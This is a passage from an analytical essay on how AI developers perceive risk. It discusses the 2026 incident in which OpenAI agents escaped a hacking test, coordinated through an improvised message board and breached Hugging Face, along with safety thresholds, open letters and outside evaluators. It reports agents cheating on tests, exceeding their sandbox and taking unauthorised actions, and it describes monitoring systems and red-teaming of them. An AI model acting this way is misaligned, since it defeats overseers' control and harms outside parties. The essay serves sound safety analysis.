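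Information did get lost between people, in a clear instance of structural secrecy. In June, responders had worked out that the agents were using the server as an improvised message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the board existed, or did not see its significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team within OpenAI knew, but the people with the authority to stop the tests may not have.

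The decision on 27 June is the most relevant to risk perception, because responders knew about suspicious behaviour and let it continue. OpenAI does not explain why. The responders may have thought it was normal for agents to probe a network during a hacking test. If so, they misjudged where the test ended, a mistake that even someone who had never seen an AI agent could have made.

They may also have seen so many agents cheat that one more did not stand out. OpenAI describes this general kind of cheating as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models, and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Engineers who deal with dozens of harmless tricks could easily class a serious escape as another one. This would be an erosion of risk perception, but only the responders themselves or earlier alerts could provide evidence of it. If the responders had stopped tests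 over milder activity in the spring, their standards had probably slipped by June, but if they had never stopped a test for such a reason, they may not have had a higher standard before.

Barkett and colleagues mention the incident when discussing false assurance from past success. However, OpenAI's report covers mostly what the agents did, with little on whether earlier uneventful tests had reassured anyone. The independent investigators can't fill this gap, because their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier episodes in training.

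The response in early July is easier to interpret as learning, though incomplete learning. Responders found a compromised server, took it offline, closed the routes the agents had used, and told the manufacturer about the flaw. They resumed testing within two days. Anyone who thought the problem was a faulty server had good reason to feel safer after the fix, but anyone who thought it was agents determined to get out had much less, because the same kind of agents would soon be looking for another way out, and they found one on 8 July.

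### What changed afterwards

OpenAI acted quickly once it connected its agents with the attack. On 20 July, it blocked the test from running. By 23 July, it had shut down the work it knew of involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. A month later, some model work was still on hold and the release of Astra was delayed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

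New evidence from the July attack partly explains the contrast with June. The attack showed that hundreds of agents could work together for days and damage another company. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the incident surprising and a major warning shot. If it surprised a specialist in AI risk, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have become more worried too.

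But agents that take over a server and reach the internet already reveal much of the danger, even if they harm no outsider. If staff had judged the earlier events by what could have happened, there would probably have been at least a partial halt in June. Their muted reaction fits the research on near misses. It also fits ordinary self-interest, since an attack on an internal server usually doesn't bring lawyers, regulators and journalists the way an attack on another company does.

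According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", said it had forced the company to pause training, and later said the world might have to pace AI development. The shock could have restored alarm that had faded, as in dishabituation, or he may never have been very alarmed about such a breach before. Only a record of how he felt about earlier escapes could show which explanation is right.

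OpenAI's most useful change may be a rule that does not depend on how worried staff feel. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts from its new monitors to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders let the test keep running because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could show there was nothing to worry about. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

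OpenAI was still responding to incidents two months after the shock, when it paused some training in September to investigate further unauthorised actions by its models. If the shock had only revived staff's alarm for a few weeks, their response should have weakened by then. But the new rules could have produced the pause even if staff had already calmed down.

### Voiced concern in 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would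 be for slowing down if that ever became necessary, so a person could sign without wanting a slowdown yet.

A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a slightly later count. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, it found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

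The signatories chose to sign, so their views don't represent those of all employees. The other 90 percent of Anthropic's staff may have agreed with the letter but disliked open letters, or not heard about it in time. The differences between companies are more informative. OpenAI's employees had just seen their own company's models attack another firm, yet they signed at about a third of the rate of Anthropic's. If the attack had been the main reason for signing, one might expect OpenAI's rate to be higher. Anthropic may have hired more worried people, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, which would have made signing easier for its employees.

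Of the statement's first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. They could not have signed to impress anyone, and some presumably feared consequences. This weakens the objection that signing took little courage, and may even have served the signatories' interests, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

A few signatories described a change in their own views, which the signature count does not measure. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, "and right now I kind of wish it was harder". A colleague who signs as viemccoy wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needs more work than people had thought. These comments are evidence against the idea that working on stronger models always makes people calmer. Learning, a sharp event and sensitisation would each explain them about equally well, and people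 may misremember what they used to think.

Jacob Coxon, who had also signed, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). In his announcement, reproduced by Harici (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested. Leaving two months before the vesting date cost him money, which makes it hard to dismiss his concern as marketing for Anthropic.

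His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he had become more worried, since he may have thought the same in 2023. His account of his former employers also points to more than one explanation. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was racing because it considered itself the only responsible developer. That describes people who see the danger and continue anyway. He also warned that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes", which sounds more like a failure of risk perception, though daily exposure did not necessarily cause it.

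Employees were leaving over such concerns before the July attack. *'World in peril'* (NE Herald, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February with a warning that the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that others had made versions of Coxon's argument before him. Much of the change in September was in the size of the audience, since Coxon's post received more than 115 million views.

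The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, echoed Coxon's concerns and acknowledged that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI. As noted earlier, he puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes a video from later in September in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high".

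Both figures are at least twice the 2023 median among AI researchers, but that does not show that researchers' concern has risen. Hubinger and Nanda are safety researchers, who probably chose their field because they were worried. Nanda's video was also part of a campaign by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to publicise such concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk* suggests how much self-selection might matter. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, about three times the average among AI researchers on a similar question. The wording and date of the questions also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

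Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman quickly agreed. This was a marked change in what Amodei asked for, though he had described the danger as grave for much longer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an older interview in which he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. He could have changed his mind about policy without changing that estimate, either because the models he feared now seemed closer or because the July attack had made rivals more willing to cooperate.

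Leaders of AI companies have voiced alarm for years. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as Time reported. Their companies then spent three years building much stronger models. Neither ignorance of the danger nor fear of mentioning it explains why they did not change course.

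The same gap appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the month their chief executives endorsed a slowdown. OpenAI did act on its caution to some extent by holding back a more powerful model. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how far rivals prevent them from slowing down. Employees in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If they are right, an engineer who is still frightened has a career incentive to help with the next release.

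## Fixed reference points set in advance

Because staff may grow calmer as models improve, a company can decide in advance which results should alarm it. A fixed reference point pairs a result, such as a model taking over a particular test network, with a response, such as halting research on that model. The company writes both down before any model can produce that result, keeps the test unchanged, and compares every later model with the original standard. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are the main real-world example.

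In the surprise model, a standard set in advance is a fixed baseline. It can work without making anyone more frightened. An engineer who has grown used to escapes may feel nothing when a model crosses the line, but the company still halts the research. The company also decides when to halt before it has a finished model waiting for release. The drawback is that the people who set the standard know less about the models than the people who will apply it.

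### One threshold, four models

Suppose that in January a company builds a copy of a small firm's computer network. It will give each new model 20 attempts to take over the network without human help. If a model succeeds at least 10 times, staff will stop using it for research until they move it to a more secure environment. Four models follow during the year.

| Model | Successes in 20 attempts | Judged against the previous model | Judged against the January standard |
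|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2 | No comparison | Continue |
| Birch | 5 | Slightly better, perhaps by chance | Continue |
| Cedar | 8 | Slightly better, perhaps by chance | Continue |
| Elm | 11 | Slightly better, perhaps by chance | Halt |

A reviewer who compares each model with its predecessor can honestly report three times that nothing has clearly changed. At success rates like these, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes roughly 30 to 43 percent of the time. A gap as large as the one between Ash and Elm would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The January standard stops Elm even if everyone who worked with Cedar finds Elm unremarkable.

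Chance also affects results measured against a fixed standard. A model that would succeed in half of all attempts in the long run has a 25 percent chance of succeeding in 8 or fewer out of 20, so Cedar may already have been as capable as the models the company wanted to stop. A trigger of 7 successes would have missed such a model only 6 percent of the time, and Cedar's result would have caused the halt.

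Keeping the test unchanged is hard when software tools improve. If Elm has better tools than Ash had, part of the increase in score comes from the tools. But real attackers would use the better tools, so a test without them would understate the danger. The company could test Elm with both the old and new tools, and run Ash again with the new ones. It should also decide in January which attempts don't count. Otherwise, someone may notice in December that two of Elm's successes relied on a badly configured server, and argue that its score is really only 9.

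### Lakes that freeze or don't

A threshold turns a gradual rise into a yes-or-no answer, which may be easier to notice. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with climate data in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, a series of experiments with 799 people. In one design, some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's gradually rising winter temperatures, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both datasets to have equally strong trends.

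People who saw the lake data thought that climate change had affected the town more. *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that they also perceived a greater change in how often the lake froze and, more surprisingly, in the temperature. The results were similar with real lake and temperature records. According to Grist, people who saw the yes-or-no chart also thought climate change caused more abrupt changes.

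By analogy, scores of 2, 5, 8 and 11 might look like slow warming, while the same results recorded against a threshold as "no, no, no, yes" might look like a lake that has stopped freezing. But the participants judged the complete history of someone else's town in one sitting. AI developers see one new result at a time, know a lot about what it means, and may have a stake in the answer. The lake could also freeze again the next winter, whereas an AI threshold, once crossed, usually stays crossed.

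Perceiving more change doesn't necessarily mean perceiving it more accurately, either. People who saw the lake chart thought the temperature had changed more, although the underlying trends were equivalent. The format may have corrected an underestimate or created an overestimate, and we can't tell which without a correct answer to compare the ratings with.

Yes-or-no answers also hide differences between models. Ash and Cedar both count as "no", although Cedar succeeded four times as often. Every model after Elm will probably count as "yes", so the chart will look flat again. The company would do better to set several thresholds and report the scores as well.

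### Anthropic's moving lines

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months.

Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes, including these:

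| Date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and adapt without help automatically requires stricter safeguards | Such a model prompts more tests and faster preparation | The old trigger was provisional, and abilities at that level did not need the stricter safeguards | None had reached a potentially harmful threshold, according to Anthropic |
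| May 2025 | Stricter security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | The main threats did not depend on insiders stealing a model | Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that month |
| February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Separate plans for the company and recommendations for the industry | Tests were ambiguous, governments slow, and some safeguards too hard for one company | Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a research threshold |
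| July 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress, without a clear comparison | Progress must also be twice as fast as the best rate before AI contributed much | Discussion had exposed problems with the definition | Models may have been at the line a week later |

In the 2024 revision, Anthropic relaxed one trigger and also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the people who think the model is safe, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. But a reviewer may find the same case for safety more convincing after reading five like it, whereas a test result of 11 successes out of 20 would not change.

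The same revision removed a sixfold buffer between current models and the thresholds, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and said frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests. The revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

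That research threshold later moved in a way that looks more like a shifting baseline. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". By July, the policy no longer had a separate entry-level threshold. The threshold now required either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration in progress. The policy notes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

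While the lower threshold was in force, crossing it would have required Anthropic to report on the risks from models that pursue goals of their own. The company had already promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. The threshold still led to extra safety work, even though it became vague just when the company needed it.

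Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to widespread internal use. Staff's experience with the model after that date can't have prompted the rewrite, but Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very strong, which could have influenced it.

### When progress counts as twice as fast

In version 3.0, the threshold for dramatic acceleration was that AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast may still make less than twice the progress, for example if they have to share the same computers.

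The July revision also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in other improvements. Suppose AI capabilities rose by 10 points last year and would rise by only 5 this year without AI tools. If the tools keep the increase at 10, they have doubled this year's progress, but progress is no faster than before. This would not cross the threshold, which Anthropic intended to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

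In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, producing a ninefold effective increase. Doubling the rate of progress then means getting two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The threshold is met only if it is also plausible that automated research, rather than causes such as extra staff, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

In June, Fortune (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that AI had not yet begun to build its own successors without human direction, but could do so soon. The revision took effect on 8 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated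 the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's unpublished figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 2 means 81-fold growth and a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. Even after the definition had been revised several times, informed people could apply it and reach different conclusions.

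The choice of baseline also matters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but AI may already have been speeding up research at that earlier point. The threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, which is a better reference point because it stays fixed.

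On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The July revision had therefore not made the threshold unreachable. Anthropic did not announce a halt and wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its planned measures at this threshold include detailed records of all critical AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

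Anthropic also concedes in the filings that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it occurred. A threshold that includes expected progress can therefore be safer than one that applies only to finished models. But it is less fixed, because the people who forecast progress may be those whose judgement the threshold was supposed to replace.

### Responses that depend on rivals

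A company can weaken a threshold without moving it by changing what it will do when a model crosses it. If the company that tested Elm had promised to halt only when its rivals did the same, the score of 11 would have had little practical effect.

Some of the promises in Anthropic's current policy depend on what its competitors do. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed them, delaying development if necessary. It makes no such promise if a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

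This leaves the most freedom where competitive pressure is probably strongest. Anthropic (2026) also argued that a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Its earlier policy would have required it to meet its standards whatever its rivals did. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if careful companies stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It changed its commitments to prepare for this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

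The new version tightened other rules. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must now approve the risk report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. For novel biological weapons, the policy suggests measuring how much a model helps compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which keeps later releases out of the baseline.

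When OpenAI added its own clause on rivals in April 2025, it also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category. The old framework's Critical level covered a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly requires a response from society, but not that this excused the company from tracking it. The change matters more than a small adjustment to the wording because it leaves no persuasion threshold for a model to cross.

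*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the new version's structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but finds little commitment because the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Coggins and colleagues, whom Barkett and colleagues cite, go further in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group, which supports their concern.

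A framework can affect what a company does even if it guarantees nothing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

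The break-in at Hugging Face had also prompted these measures, so the threshold was not the only cause. But OpenAI introduced at least one specifically because of its judgement about Astra. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only during training and tests. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for certainty. This is the best public example of a preset threshold leading to a costly response.

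At the same time, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. The revision could extend safeguards to more of the training process, or change the threshold that Astra had just reached.

### Testing for learning and drift

Barkett and colleagues' test distinguishes learning, which it links to new safety information, from drift, which it links to competitive events. They also expect drift to make policy language more permissive and entrench clauses about rivals, and learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds.

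By these criteria, the record is mixed. Anthropic's 2024 revision cited practical experience with tests, which fits learning, although it relaxed several requirements. OpenAI's August 2026 measures also fit learning, because they became stricter after an attack and new test results. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals fits drift. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits both, since its reasons included ambiguous test results as well as competition and politics.

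The test also doesn't cover a third kind of event, when a company's own model comes close to the threshold. Such a model gives staff new information about what the threshold means and a new reason to want it moved. Before Opus 4.6, Anthropic may have had no need to decide exactly what automating a researcher's work involved. Once it had that model, the question became urgent and the answer had immediate consequences.

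The direction of the revisions can also mislead. In April and July 2026, Anthropic rejected interpretations that would have made its research threshold easier to cross. In May, it revised its threshold for novel biological weapons to focus on models that can replace scarce human experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes other routes to a weapon. If the old wording had been as likely to be too narrow as too broad, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three changes narrowed the thresholds.

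Companies may set some capability thresholds too strictly and others too leniently, and they discover the strict ones first. As models improve, they reach a strict threshold early, and staff notice that it would stop a model they consider harmless. A lenient threshold causes no trouble until much later. Revisions made in good faith will therefore tend to loosen thresholds at first, even if as many were originally too lenient as too strict.

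Timing is also weak evidence when events are frequent. If competitive events occurred at random about once a month, and a researcher counted any revision within 30 days after one as a response, about 63 percent of revisions would qualify by chance, or about five of Anthropic's eight. The same would be true of equally frequent safety incidents. Researchers would have to choose the events and the time window before looking at the revisions, and preferably have people who did not know the dates judge whether each revision was stricter.

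Internal drafts would reveal more than the public versions because they could show when staff proposed a change. If staff proposed a clearer definition of a threshold before they knew how the next model would score, that score can't have motivated the proposal. If they proposed it a day after a model crossed the old threshold, pressure would be a more likely cause, though the result might still have exposed a real flaw. Neither the drafts nor the public versions would show whether staff had become less afraid.

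### When a company should move the line

Developers can have good reason to revise early thresholds. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Keeping the old tests would have kept the reference point fixed, but it wouldn't have made them a good measure of danger.

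GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. And if companies could never relax a rule, they would have reason to write only weak ones. Mowshowitz accepts this, but thinks they should need much better evidence to relax a rule than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He would sometimes keep a threshold even if crossing it seemed harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model should expect to find excuses for relaxing it.

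Feynman's account of the shuttle's engines gives some support to his concern, because NASA relaxed its limit on running time after turbine blades had cracked. Its officials had an explanation for the change, but an explanation offered after a rule has become inconvenient deserves more scrutiny than the same explanation offered before the test.

A company that revises its rules could continue to judge its current model by the old ones and apply the new ones only to models whose training has not yet begun. If Elm scored 11, for example, the company would halt its research on Elm and could then argue for a higher threshold for the next model. This approach would sometimes cause unnecessary delays. But the company would have much less incentive to find flaws in a threshold just before a release, and staff who still wanted to change the rule would have a more credible case.

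There should be an exception for making rules stricter. If a test turns out to miss a dangerous ability, the company should correct it immediately. It could also publish each model's result under both the old and new wording for a year or two. Anthropic already lists changes to its thresholds at the start of its *Risk Report* (2026), and publishing both results would also let readers see whether those changes affected the conclusion about a model.

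### Outside tests, written forecasts and premortems

A test that an outside body controls is harder for a developer to adjust. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. If the network, the tools and the definition of success stay the same, evaluators can compare a new model's result directly with those of much older models.

Even a stable test eventually stops being informative. Once models pass it on every attempt, it can't measure further improvement, and if its details become public, later models may have trained on them. The body in charge should then add a harder test and run several models on both so that the results can be compared. If it just retires the easier test, people may forget that models once failed it.

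A written forecast can give an individual a fixed reference point. Suppose Marta writes in January that a model able to take over the test network in half its attempts would justify a halt, and that there is a 20 percent chance of one arriving by December. When such a model, Elm, arrives in November, her forecast shows that progress was faster than she expected, while her statement about the halt shows how dangerous she thought such a model would be before she had worked with one. If she now opposes the halt, she has to explain what she has learned since January.

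Because Carlsmith put numbers on his beliefs in 2021, he could later notice that they implied too little fear of advanced AI. This single case doesn't show that forecasting generally makes developers more careful. Anthropic could seal and date the unpublished forecasts behind its November decision and release them later. This would let outsiders score the forecasts without revealing commercial secrets now.

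A premortem can help a team find thresholds it hasn't written yet. Before releasing Elm, a team might imagine that the model had caused a disaster after reviewers dismissed an alert about a stolen password. The team could then agree to stop the model whenever it uses a password from outside the test, and to keep it stopped until someone has investigated. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems as a way to expose hidden assumptions about acceptable risk, citing a 2007 article by Gary Klein on the method. They present no evidence that premortems improve decisions about AI releases.

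A company could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether premortems improve its risk reviews. It would give several review teams the same file on a hypothetical model, with a few serious problems hidden among routine test results, and ask a randomly chosen half to hold a premortem first. If those teams found more of the problems without raising many more false alarms, the premortem would have helped. If they only became more nervous, the company would have learned that imagining a disaster raises perceived risk, but not that it makes judgement more accurate.

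## Outside evaluators and red teams

Someone has to compare each new model with an old threshold or forecast, but a company's own staff may have grown used to the models built since then. The company can give part of that job to an outside evaluator, a person or organization it does not employ, to test its models or review its safety claims. It can also use a red team, whose members may be employees or outsiders.

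### What an outsider could add

Outside evaluators who haven't spent months dismissing harmless alerts have had less chance to get used to them. But specialists in AI evaluation test many models, often from several companies, and may come to see a fault as normal if every company's models share it.

Outsiders can also have different incentives from employees. An evaluator with no equity in the company loses nothing if a release is delayed by a month, although she may still want the company to invite her back.

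Finally, an outside evaluator can report problems without going through the developer's managers. Suppose an employee reports that a model used a stolen password, and her team lead, who is responsible for the schedule, files the report as minor. An evaluator with access to the logs could find the incident and describe it to the board or the public.

How much a second reader helps depends on what she can see. Suppose an insider and an outsider each miss 40 percent of the serious problems with a model. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 16 percent of the problems. But suppose they read the same file, which leaves out a fifth of the problems, and each overlooks a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40 percent, but now both miss 25 percent:

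0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25

A hundred more reviewers of the same file could not bring this below 20 percent. Only someone who can look beyond the file could.

### Four kinds of outsider

Outside testers differ in what they can see, who pays them, what they can publish and whether they can stop anything.

| Kind | Access | Pay | Publication | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired red team | The system under attack | Usually the developer | Usually by agreement with the developer | None |
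| Independent evaluator | Models before release, sometimes internal documents | Varies | Negotiated case by case | None |
| Government tester | Models before release, often voluntarily | Taxpayers | At the government's discretion, within any agreement | Only if the law provides it |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, records and staff | Varies | Negotiated, with redactions | None unless the developer grants it |

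One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR reviews risk reports and also provided one of the two researchers who spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the company a specific fault to correct, although they could not require the change.

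Outside testing before release is well established. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations in which outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. For its o3 model, outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

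Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version comes too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so at a much earlier stage of development, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, because a tester who receives a model a few weeks before release cannot warn anyone about what the model did in training.

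### The agreements of late 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools and systems. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights.

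OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and has access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms in more detail. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly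 to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

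This weakens the separate route for bad news. If Marta tells an evaluator that her team has stopped taking escapes seriously, there may be no document that proves it. OpenAI could decline to confirm her account, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company against rumours and employees' mistakes, but it most restricts information that nobody has written down, which includes most of what staff could say about their own sense of danger.

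Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the November agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a US government deadline of 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies could meet the December deadline before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply.

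Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence behind those conclusions.

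### One risk report, two readings

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report reached the same verdict as the company for different reasons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

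Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had also argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it further claimed that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. The first of its four arguments for this claim was an inference from its uneventful experience with earlier models, and Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change as models scale among the limitations of its assessment.

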